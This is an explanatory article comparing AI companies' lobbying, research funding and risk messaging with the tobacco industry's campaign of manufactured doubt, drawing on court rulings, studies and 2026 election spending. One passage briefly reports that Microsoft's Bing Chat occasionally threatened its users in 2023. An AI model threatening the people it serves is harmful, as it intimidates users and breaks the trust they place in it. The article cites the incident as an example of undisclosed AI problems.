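# The comparison of AI companies' lobbying and risk messaging to the tobacco industry

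## What did the tobacco industry do, and which parts of it are compared with AI companies?

Critics of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often compare them to the cigarette makers of the twentieth century, as do some researchers and a few of the companies' own executives. For more than forty years, the cigarette makers told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, while acknowledging internally that it did. People who draw the comparison suspect AI companies of using similar methods to delay regulation.

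The comparison relies heavily on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced these methods from tobacco to climate change. They use the term "tobacco strategy" for defending a product by insisting that the science of its harms is unsettled. The strategy produces manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty about a harm promoted to delay action, regardless of the evidence.

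### The cigarette companies' campaign

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies followed in 1950. By late 1953 the popular press was reporting the findings. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the leaders of all the big American tobacco firms except Liggett met at New York's Plaza Hotel on 14 December that year to plan a joint response. They soon hired John Hill's public relations firm.

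According to the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the executives agreed that no company would try to win customers by hinting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others. Calling one brand safer would have implied that cigarettes were dangerous. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill also convinced the executives to pay for science rather than shun it, and so to amplify the scientists who still doubted the link.

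The campaign went public on 4 January 1954, when newspapers across the country carried a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". In it, the industry claimed that smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health, and that more research was needed. It held this position for the next four decades. To supply the research, the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. They added a trade body, the Tobacco Institute, in 1958. Company executives sat on the boards of both. According to the D.C. Circuit, the two bodies issued misleading press releases, trained company representatives in the common message, and paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits.

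The tobacco industry borrowed some of these methods from the sugar industry, which had set up its own research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the tobacco committee in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods. Hockett could have brought knowledge of them with him, but his move doesn't show how much of that knowledge the tobacco industry used.

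The campaign's most quoted line, "Doubt is our product", comes from a nine-page 1969 document called "Smoking and Health Proposal". The archive record, reproduced in *Smoking and Health Proposal* on SourceWatch, a wiki on corporate influence, places it among the papers of Brown & Williamson. An adjacent memo shows that John Burgard, an executive vice president there, ordered the project. Some later accounts credit the document to R. J. Reynolds, possibly because Brown & Williamson later became part of that company. Nobody knows for certain who wrote it, but SourceWatch's guess is Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor.

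The document is also narrower in scope than its fame suggests. It proposed advertisements for Kool cigarettes with added text about smoking and disease, which the company later tested with focus groups. Its stated objectives went beyond raising doubt to outright denial, and included ridding the public of the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer.

Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy better in May 1972, when he wrote to the institute's president that the industry had spent nearly twenty years on a "holding strategy". He said it consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (also quoted by SourceWatch), defending people's right to smoke without urging them to, and encouraging research as the only way to resolve the health question.

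Outsiders can read such memos because of a leak and a long run of lawsuits. In May 1994 an anonymous sender called "Mr. Butts" posted 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who used them in *The Cigarette Papers*, published by University of California Press. That same year Mississippi sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Forty-six states reached a settlement in 1998. According to Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco*, the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay $206 billion over twenty-five years and to disband the bodies they had used to spread doubt. Litigation also forced companies to release internal files, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library lists 14 million tobacco documents in its archive. The record is still incomplete, partly because eleven senior people at Philip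 Morris violated a court order to preserve documents. The judge fined the company $2.75 million for this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco companies under a racketeering law best known for its use against organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and took in almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run an illegal enterprise to defraud smokers. They had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, falsely marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful, and suppressed research that contradicted their claims. She also found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible, less hazardous designs. The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. The corrective statements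 that Kessler ordered the companies to publish did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

### Why asking for more research works better than denial

A company that responds to strong evidence by asserting the opposite has to defend that assertion, and it will probably lose. In *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), an interview on the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Oreskes explained the alternative, which is to say only that there is a lot of uncertainty and that more research is needed. An honest scientist has to concede that some uncertainty exists, because active research always involves some. The scientist is then on the defensive, explaining why the remaining gaps don't matter much, which is harder to get across than the claim that they do.

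Next, the spokesman offers a public debate. Scientists tend to accept because they believe in open argument. But a debate has two sides, so the audience comes away thinking that experts disagree. According to Oreskes, the scientist loses as soon as she agrees to take part, because the spokesman doesn't need to win the debate to create that impression.

Confusion then helps the industry, because a new rule requires a decision. If legislators feel unable to make one, the product stays on sale under the existing rules.

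Calling for more research also helps the industry by attracting people who have no sympathy for it, because scientists like doing research and there is always more to do. Oreskes gives the example of the US climate research programme that took shape under the first President Bush around 1990. She does not think it was necessarily malicious, but it fed the idea that it was too early to act. Bush nevertheless signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, which committed the country to act on what scientists already knew. Governments can fund research and act at the same time, so the strategy depends on making research a condition of acting.

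Besides casting doubt on the evidence, cigarette companies appealed to freedom. They told Americans that the real issue was whether the government should decide how they lived, which moved the debate from facts to values, where medical evidence counts for less. In court, the emphasis on personal choice eventually led the companies to contradict their doubt campaign. According to Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the newer defence was that everyone had always known smoking was bad for you, so a smoker who fell ill had only himself to blame. An industry can evidently use public awareness of a danger as well as public ignorance of it, which is relevant to AI companies that advertise the dangers of their own products.

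### From cigarettes to climate

Brandt (2012), in *Inventing conflicts of interest*, notes that a number of other industries have since followed the tobacco industry's approach. *Merchants of Doubt* describes how a handful of people helped spread it. The book centres on four physicists who had become prominent through American weapons and rocketry programmes during the Cold War. The best known, Frederick Seitz, had been president of the National Academy of Sciences and later oversaw a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. Oreskes and Conway, who wrote the book, first came across the group as critics of climate science. They then found the connection to tobacco, which struck them as odd because the physicists were not specialists in either subject.

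Money is a poor explanation for what the physicists did. In the Your Undivided Attention interview, Oreskes says that in their private papers the men discussed liberty, but never seriously discussed whether smoking causes cancer. They feared that if the government could restrict cigarettes or fuel, it would go on to restrict everything else, and they saw environmental and health regulation as a back door to communism.

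ExxonMobil is a more conventional corporate case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared what the company's scientists wrote with what the company told newspaper readers. About 80 per cent of both the internal documents and the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused. Only 12 per cent of the company's paid newspaper editorials did, and 81 per cent of them expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the analysis, and Oreskes is hardly neutral, but the gap is very large. The case differs from the tobacco record because many of ExxonMobil's scientists published their findings in journals, which shows that a firm can promote doubt about its own research without concealing it.

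### Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Doubt also drives science, so Oreskes needs a way to tell scientific doubt from manufactured doubt. She and Conway first became suspicious because of where the physicists raised their questions. The physicists asked ordinary questions about sample sizes and the robustness of models, but they asked them in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* rather than in the conferences and journals where specialists would have answered. They were also unusually aggressive, and they were writing about subjects far outside their own fields.

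She advises lay readers to ask who benefits from a claim, and by how much. A climate scientist earns the same salary whether warming is serious or mild, whereas fossil-fuel companies have trillions of dollars at stake. Front groups, which are industry-funded but pose as citizens' organisations, are among the more dishonest sources. Another warning sign is a demand for complete certainty before anyone acts. No science can meet that standard, and nobody applies it when buying a house or getting married.

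Her model of honest uncertainty is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments signed it knowing there was much they did not understand, and they set dates for reviewing the evidence and tightening or loosening the limits. This suggests that anyone who pleads uncertainty should also be judged by what they propose to do in the meantime.

These are grounds for suspicion, but they are weak evidence of whether the doubt is correct. Asking who benefits would only partly have identified the physicists, who acted largely from conviction. Many honest scientists also write in newspapers, often to warn people about something.

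### Five claims inside one comparison

The argument that AI companies behave like tobacco companies combines several claims. They need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

1. *The company knows of a harm and hides it.* This was the heart of the racketeering case, and it took internal documents to prove. The appeals court described evidence that the manufacturers had understood for some time, better than regulators or public health experts did, how smokers of low-tar brands inhale more deeply to make up the nicotine. Liggett is a useful exception. Kessler found that it had left the conspiracy, in part by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer.

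2. *The company promotes doubt.* Public statements are enough to show that a company disputes a harm. Showing that it does so in order to delay action requires evidence of purpose, such as Panzer's memo, or at least a clear mismatch between what it says to different audiences.

3. *The company funds research to its advantage.* Nobody has to falsify a result for this to be true. When the manufacturers began to worry about secondhand smoke they jointly created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which according to the D.C. Circuit gave their studies "the appearance of independence". Brandt argues that the whole campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between industry and academia.

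4. *The company lobbies against rules.* Nearly every industry does, so on its own this is weak evidence of a likeness to tobacco. The tactics and their effects are more telling. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a Philip Morris plan known as "sand in the gears", which used political and administrative manoeuvres to hold up a federal assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke for two and a half years.

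5. *The science is already settled.* People tend to assume that this was so for tobacco from the start, and it was not. The section headings of Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, state that between 1953 and 1964 the evidence against smoking grew "although no consensus had yet been reached", and that the Surgeon General's report of 1964 represented the consensus. The companies' campaign was by then ten years old. What made it fraudulent in that first decade was that they recognised privately what they denied in public. The lack of a scientific consensus about AI's dangers therefore does not clear AI companies of manufacturing doubt, though it does leave open that a company which calls the evidence uncertain is simply right.

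## Do AI companies and their allies manufacture doubt about AI's dangers?

Some people in and around the AI industry have plainly expressed doubt about AI's dangers. The main critics have no internal memo like Fred Panzer's showing that the purpose is delay, so they base their case on public statements and research funding.

### An early warning about superintelligence

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, drew the comparison with tobacco in 2018 when writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Some people feared it could cause human extinction, while others doubted that anyone would build it or that it would be dangerous. Baum didn't take sides, but asked whether somebody could use the doubters' arguments politically.

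He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicized scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. The same person can have both motives, and a politicized sceptic may still be right about the facts.

Baum found only "hints" of politicized scepticism. The sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns and rarely attacked their opponents personally. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni quoted someone comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, he later apologised. But AI academics had a reason to play down grand predictions, since earlier ones had ended in disappointment and funding cuts. Executives such as Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had also dismissed the worries, and their companies stood to lose from regulation. Baum conceded that talk of Zuckerberg's motives might be conjecture.

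Baum nevertheless thought that a campaign to spread doubt could work better for superintelligence than it had for tobacco. Outsiders assessed the harms of smoking, whereas the people who know most about advanced AI are often the ones building it. He compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Many AI researchers were also already sceptical, so a company could find sincere sceptics without paying any.

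The uncertainty about AI's dangers would also be hard to resolve. Climate projections rest on some fairly simple physics, but nobody has an equally simple account of intelligence, and building a superintelligence to see whether it is safe could cause a catastrophe. Finally, companies such as Facebook and Google have a large influence on what people read, which cigarette makers never had.

These are reasons to expect a campaign to succeed if someone ran one, not evidence that anyone is running one. Expertise could also work against such a campaign, because people who build AI can raise the alarm with unusual authority. Baum cited a survey of 45 projects working towards AI that can reason across many subjects, and only two of the projects dismissed the risks. But he pointed out that an AI company's publicity could contradict its own scientists, as ExxonMobil's had. Doubt among researchers has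 probably become less useful to a campaign since 2018, because it grew out of decades of disappointment and AI has since done much that doubters thought remote.

### The same words in 1965, 1990 and 2024

By 2024 the argument was about a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Several of the bill's opponents called for evidence-based AI policy, the position that costly AI rules should wait for strong evidence of the risks they address.

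Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that industries have previously used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They printed three quotations with the subject blacked out and invited readers to guess which were about AI. One speaker wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", another complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", and a third called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

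A footnote gives the answers. The first was a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and the third was Fred Singer, arguing against climate action in 1990. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress made the complaint about hypothetical risks in a 2024 letter to Newsom about SB 1047.

Anyone who wants delay can call for more evidence, however strong the evidence already is, so such a call is a reason to look more closely at the person making it. But no one can tell the motive from the wording alone, and nobody has produced internal files about Lofgren's letter like the ones that exposed the tobacco companies.

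The similar wording also can't show who is right. The doctor spoke a year after the Surgeon General's report had set out a consensus on smoking, while experts in 2024 disagreed widely about catastrophic risks from AI. A medicines regulator who refuses to approve a drug without trial results is also demanding positive evidence before acting. Casper and colleagues picked these sentences for their similarity, and could presumably have found similar ones from people who asked for evidence and turned out to be right. They also warn against jumping to conclusions from quotes taken out of context.

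It is more revealing to see whether doubters change their position when the evidence changes, which the tobacco companies did not do. The evidence about AI changed quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that OpenAI had by then described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to one model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Anyone who repeats the 2024 letter unchanged today is therefore making a much weaker argument than its signatories did.

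The California report also uses tobacco and oil as case studies to argue that governments need transparency and outside checks. It states that the comparison is not meant to suggest AI companies share those industries' motives. It also argues that policymakers needn't wait for observed harm, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

### The accused and their answer

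Casper and colleagues made the more concrete charge that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its seventeen authors. Joelle Pineau, listed under McGill University, was also vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Ion Stoica, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name those authors or the organizations.

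The criticism is fair, because readers of a political article deserve to know about such ties. But calling them "conveniently hidden" goes too far, since these were prominent people in publicly known jobs. The omission is also no evidence that money shaped the argument, which twelve other authors signed too. The two groups were also talking to each other, as Casper and colleagues thank two of the seventeen authors, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions.

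The seventeen proposed something quite different from the tobacco strategy, in which companies called for more research but didn't ask for their products to be monitored in the meantime. The seventeen wrote that the evidence for "highly committal policy" "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because they worried that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. But they also expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future, and wanted an early warning system as soon as possible. They favoured more transparency about advanced models and suggested that a registry of capable ones might help.

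Casper and colleagues' better objection is that the proposals were vague. A legislator could support all of them for years without passing anything. The article calls for a registry and incident reporting without giving regulators a specific role in either. One of its four milestones is a taxonomy of AI risks, something other researchers had already published.

Arvind Narayanan, another of the seventeen, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical than the group as a whole. Casper and colleagues quote their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which calls it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because no past data exists to calibrate the estimate. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the pair's view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and says that to view AI as normal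 "is not to understate its impact".

Their most recent statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on, among other things, the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. They also want society to build up its defences rather than rely on making the models safe. But they expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They contrast this with a view they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles.

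That makes them unlikely to be speaking for the industry. They look like intellectual sceptics by Baum's definition, since they publish their reasons and ask for evidence that could prove them wrong. A company could still quote them to a legislator to help stop a bill, and Baum had warned that others could use honest scepticism this way.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing understanding.

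In 2023, Microsoft's AI-powered browsing assistant, Bing Chat, occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. If companies decide what to disclose, a government that waits for published evidence is partly waiting for the companies to release it. Lawyers advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, in case the documents turn up in court.

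The paper lists fifteen goals to change this. For instance, developers would have to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents, assess risks, and have an independent party assess them too. None of this requires a government to decide beforehand which risks are real.

The downside of registration is probably larger than the paper allows. It calls the downside "practically negligible", which may be true of a form, but an independent risk assessment takes money and time. The paper's response is that leading developers have already promised to do the more demanding things on the list. It also argues that if the information leads to stricter rules later, as some fear, that will be because policymakers found it persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

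In 2024, a commentator in Transformer suggested another test of sincerity. People who want to wait for evidence can say now what evidence would change their minds and what should happen then. Such an if-then commitment might require a company to restrict access to any model that could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. The restriction would never apply if no model reached that point. The commentator argued that someone who calls for evidence but refuses to say what evidence would be enough may want no regulation at all.

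Bommasani and colleagues had asked for a similar blueprint, matching possible developments to policy responses. In July 2025 all seventeen, joined by three new co-authors, published a follow-up that went further. They listed several authors' commercial positions, including those of Li, Stoica and Liang, and warned that others had used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, giving tobacco as an example. They also recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The two camps had largely converged on process rules, but they still seem to differ over how much evidence should precede a substantive restriction.

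### Who pays for the research?

A company can create doubt without expressing it by influencing what researchers study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to measure how far Big Tech was in a position to do this. Their data end in early 2020, before the current AI boom. Their list of fourteen Big Tech companies includes OpenAI, but also Intel, Samsung and Uber.

They looked up 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, mostly on the professors' own websites and CVs, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from a Big Tech company. They then added professors who had ever worked for such a company, even as an intern, or whose graduate work one had funded. They recorded "unknown" when a professor had published too little information.

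The headline percentages leave out a large number of unknowns. The table's last two columns, calculated from the study's counts, show the percentages if none of the unknowns had a tie and if all of them did.

| Group and type of tie | Known cases only | Unknowns counted as "no" | Unknowns counted as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| All professors, any tie | 84% | 47% | 91% |
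| AI ethics authors, direct funding | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| AI ethics authors, any tie | 97% | 65% | 98% |

The true figures are probably lower than the headline ones. Professors without ties are more likely to end up as unknowns, because it takes a full CV to show that someone has no ties, while a single line on a website can show that a tie exists. Abdalla and Abdalla overstate their result when they write that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty look to Big Tech for money, since that figure is 19 of the 33 faculty whose funding they could establish, and they looked at 49. Casper and colleagues repeat the mistake when they say that a "large majority" of computer science academics have had Big Tech funding or jobs. The safest finding, which is still high, is that at least 65 per cent of the AI ethics authors at these four elite departments had some tie.

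A tie can be slight, however. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he once interned at Google, which would count as a tie under his own definition. The study also doesn't test whether the funded professors reached friendlier conclusions. Abdalla and his co-author say they cannot prove that Big Tech intends to influence academia, but they argue that the incentives distort research whether or not anyone intends it. They say they chose the tobacco analogy partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because colleagues had found it hard to believe that funding could sway them.

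*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how money can distort a field in which everyone is honest. A company can fund scientists who already use methods that are less likely to detect a harm, without interfering in their work. The funding helps them publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge other scientists' work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection" and say it happened in heart research, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeat look safe and effective.

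Companies can also shape the studies they run or join. In one paper on well-being, Meta's researchers used a lenient standard of statistical significance for benefits. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 election, which looked for harms, used a much stricter one. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6 per cent, but reported the result as not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Under the lenient standard, that result would have counted as an effect. Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, so the problem is the inconsistency. During the collaboration, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

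Almost all of the study's examples come from social media. One of the few about AI is the case of Timnit Gebru, who, according to the study, lost her job at Google after refusing to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. The same underlying conditions exist at AI companies, which also hold the data on how people use their products and decide which internal findings to publish. Outside researchers can at least question a chatbot directly, whereas nobody outside Facebook can see what its users see. The study gives good reason to expect skewed research on AI but documents little of it.

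*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with favourable studies, though they may have better channels for doing so. Counting citations also can't show whether the cited research was skewed.

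### What Oreskes makes of the labs' "science-based approach"

Naomi Oreskes has been more cautious about AI than many who use her argument. On the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* in 2025, a host told her that former OpenAI employees had raised safety concerns and that the company had responded by endorsing a "science-based approach" to AI risk. He saw this as a way to portray the critics as science-fiction fans, and asked for her reaction.

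She said that such phrases make her a little nervous, because they can be an excuse to put off regulation. But she wouldn't judge this one without knowing more about who was using it and what they meant. She was much firmer about lobbying, calling the way parts of the industry were resisting regulation "really scary and really bad".

She compared AI to the chemical industry rather than to tobacco. Chemicals brought large benefits as well as serious harms, and she expects the same of AI. She said that DuPont had long known that the persistent chemicals called PFAS were potentially harmful and spreading everywhere, yet the industry fought disclosure and regulation. Scientists now struggle to work out what any one chemical does to people, because so many are in the environment that there is no unexposed group left for comparison.

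## Does AI companies' lobbying resemble the tobacco industry's, and what is the comparison used to argue for?

The tobacco comparison was in the news again in May 2026, this time over political influence. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* reported that large AI companies had borrowed techniques from the oil, tobacco and drug industries. The article summarised *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.

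### A count of tactics in 100 news articles

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy (such as lobbying), conflicts of interest (such as officials who move into industry jobs), market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then read 100 news articles and marked each mechanism they found. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers were sharing in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

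They found 249 instances. Every shared article contained at least one, as did all but 11 of the Reuters stories. About half of the articles also contained an argument justifying the industry's influence. The table gives the share of articles with two of the mechanisms and four of the arguments. The overall figure for lobbying is calculated from the other two.

| Mechanism or argument | 25 shared articles | 75 Reuters articles | All 100 |
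|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% | 12% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% | 10% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% | 16% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The shared articles score higher on every line because the researchers collected them for being about capture. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news, and only two of those 75 stories mention lobbying. That count may understate how common lobbying is, because much of it happens in private and a reporter covering a summit may never see it.

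The labels also depended heavily on judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. Before comparing notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 options, but having no mechanism in common for a third of the articles is a poor result. The pairs then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. In one case, a reader had classed a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government.

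Some of the study's categories don't fit the word "capture" well. One of the most common, evasion of the law, consists largely of companies breaking or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. A company's copyright infringement, for example, doesn't give it control over a regulator. The study covers Apple, Amazon and Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of what it counts is older behaviour by the largest technology firms.

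Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion has to rest on other evidence, and they do cite some. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from documents it obtained that technology companies had won weaker safety obligations and exemptions for some of their main AI products in EU law. Evidence like this, which follows a particular rule from proposal to final text, is stronger than the article count.

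Birhane and colleagues also draw on a 2024 study of how AI companies influence policy, for which Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The channels of influence identified in the study included agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and priorities regulators take up, and information management. Experts can describe private dealings that never reach the news, but some of what they report may be suspicion rather than observation.

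### How much of this is like tobacco?

The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, mentions tobacco in its opening sentence, but the paper it describes does not systematically compare AI companies with tobacco companies. The researchers based their list of mechanisms partly on earlier research into the tobacco, oil and drug industries, so they were likely to find those industries' tactics. They did not apply the list to an industry with a better reputation. News about airlines or banks would probably also contain many examples of lobbying and complaints about red tape.

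Only one of the 27 mechanisms comes close to manufactured doubt. Birhane and colleagues call it "undermining risks/harms", and it covers companies that disregard, hide or play down the dangers of AI. The arguments they recorded most often are about the drawbacks of regulation, and none of the eleven recurring arguments is that AI's harms are unproven. This is partly because the researchers would have recorded a denial of harm as a mechanism instead. But it suggests that companies often oppose a rule without disputing the danger it addresses. Cigarette makers could not easily do that, since few people would accept lung cancer in exchange for innovation.

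Two of the rarer arguments are more like the tobacco industry's. One is that regulators should wait until the technology has matured. This resembles the tobacco industry's call for more research, although the purpose of waiting is to build products rather than study them. The other is that regulation threatens people's freedoms and rights.

Tran and colleagues cite research by Hemmerich and colleagues on comments sent to the US Food and Drug Administration about proposed tobacco rules. Opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed. In comments to US regulators on AI, all types of commenter cited both peer-reviewed papers and preprints, in almost equal numbers overall. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Tran and colleagues grouped commenters by organisation and not by whether they supported a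 rule. Preprints are also normal in AI research. Still, the AI comments show no sign of the pattern found for tobacco.

### Lobbying budgets and the 2026 midterms

The available lobbying totals are large, but they cover the whole technology sector and don't separate spending on AI rules from spending on matters such as advertising or app stores. In *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, Jones and Sunderland (2025) put Big Tech's spending on lobbying Congress at $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. Technology companies' spending on EU lobbying has reached €151 million a year, 55 per cent more than in 2021, according to research by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported by TechCentral.ie. Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinationals, told the same outlet that AI firms were using the oil and tobacco industries' tactics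 with far more money.

Election spending is easier to tie to AI. Much of it goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

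The money came from two opposing networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. These gifts came from individuals, not from OpenAI itself. Citation Needed, White's publication, points out that an affiliated group called Build American AI does not have to name its donors, so the public record of donors is incomplete.

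The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and an AI company is one of its main funders. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation to Public First Action, the non-profit that heads the network, bringing the company's total to $40 million. Anthropic made the donation on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), and that money can be spent on campaigns.

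Anthropic therefore funded the side that favours regulation, but not directly its election work. The distinction is real but limited, because money for public education and policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns. The law restricts how far this can go, since a non-profit of this type cannot make election work its primary activity. Lawyers have usually taken this to mean less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

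It is also unclear how far the network depends on Anthropic. Citation Needed describes the company as its chief funder, but when Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) appeared at the end of June, Anthropic had given only $20 million of the $80 million. Citation Needed also reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its own business. They may be right, and a company can want a rule both because it is prudent and because it hurts competitors.

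### One race in New York

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who helped write the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. He ran in a Democratic congressional primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

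By then, Leading the Future supported the final version of the law. According to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future cited its support as proof that it did not oppose state laws, but it still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a tougher law.

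Leading the Future has backed a weakened law and campaigned for a national one that would override state laws, which is some of the best evidence that AI lobbying resembles tobacco lobbying. A research review cited by Birhane and colleagues lists two similar tactics among the tobacco industry's methods of influencing marketing rules: policy substitution, or getting a weaker measure in place of a stronger one, and pre-emption, in which a law made at one level of government blocks stricter laws below it. However, companies in any industry would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a national law can be strict. Pre-emption looks like a way to avoid rules in this case because the group wants light regulation.

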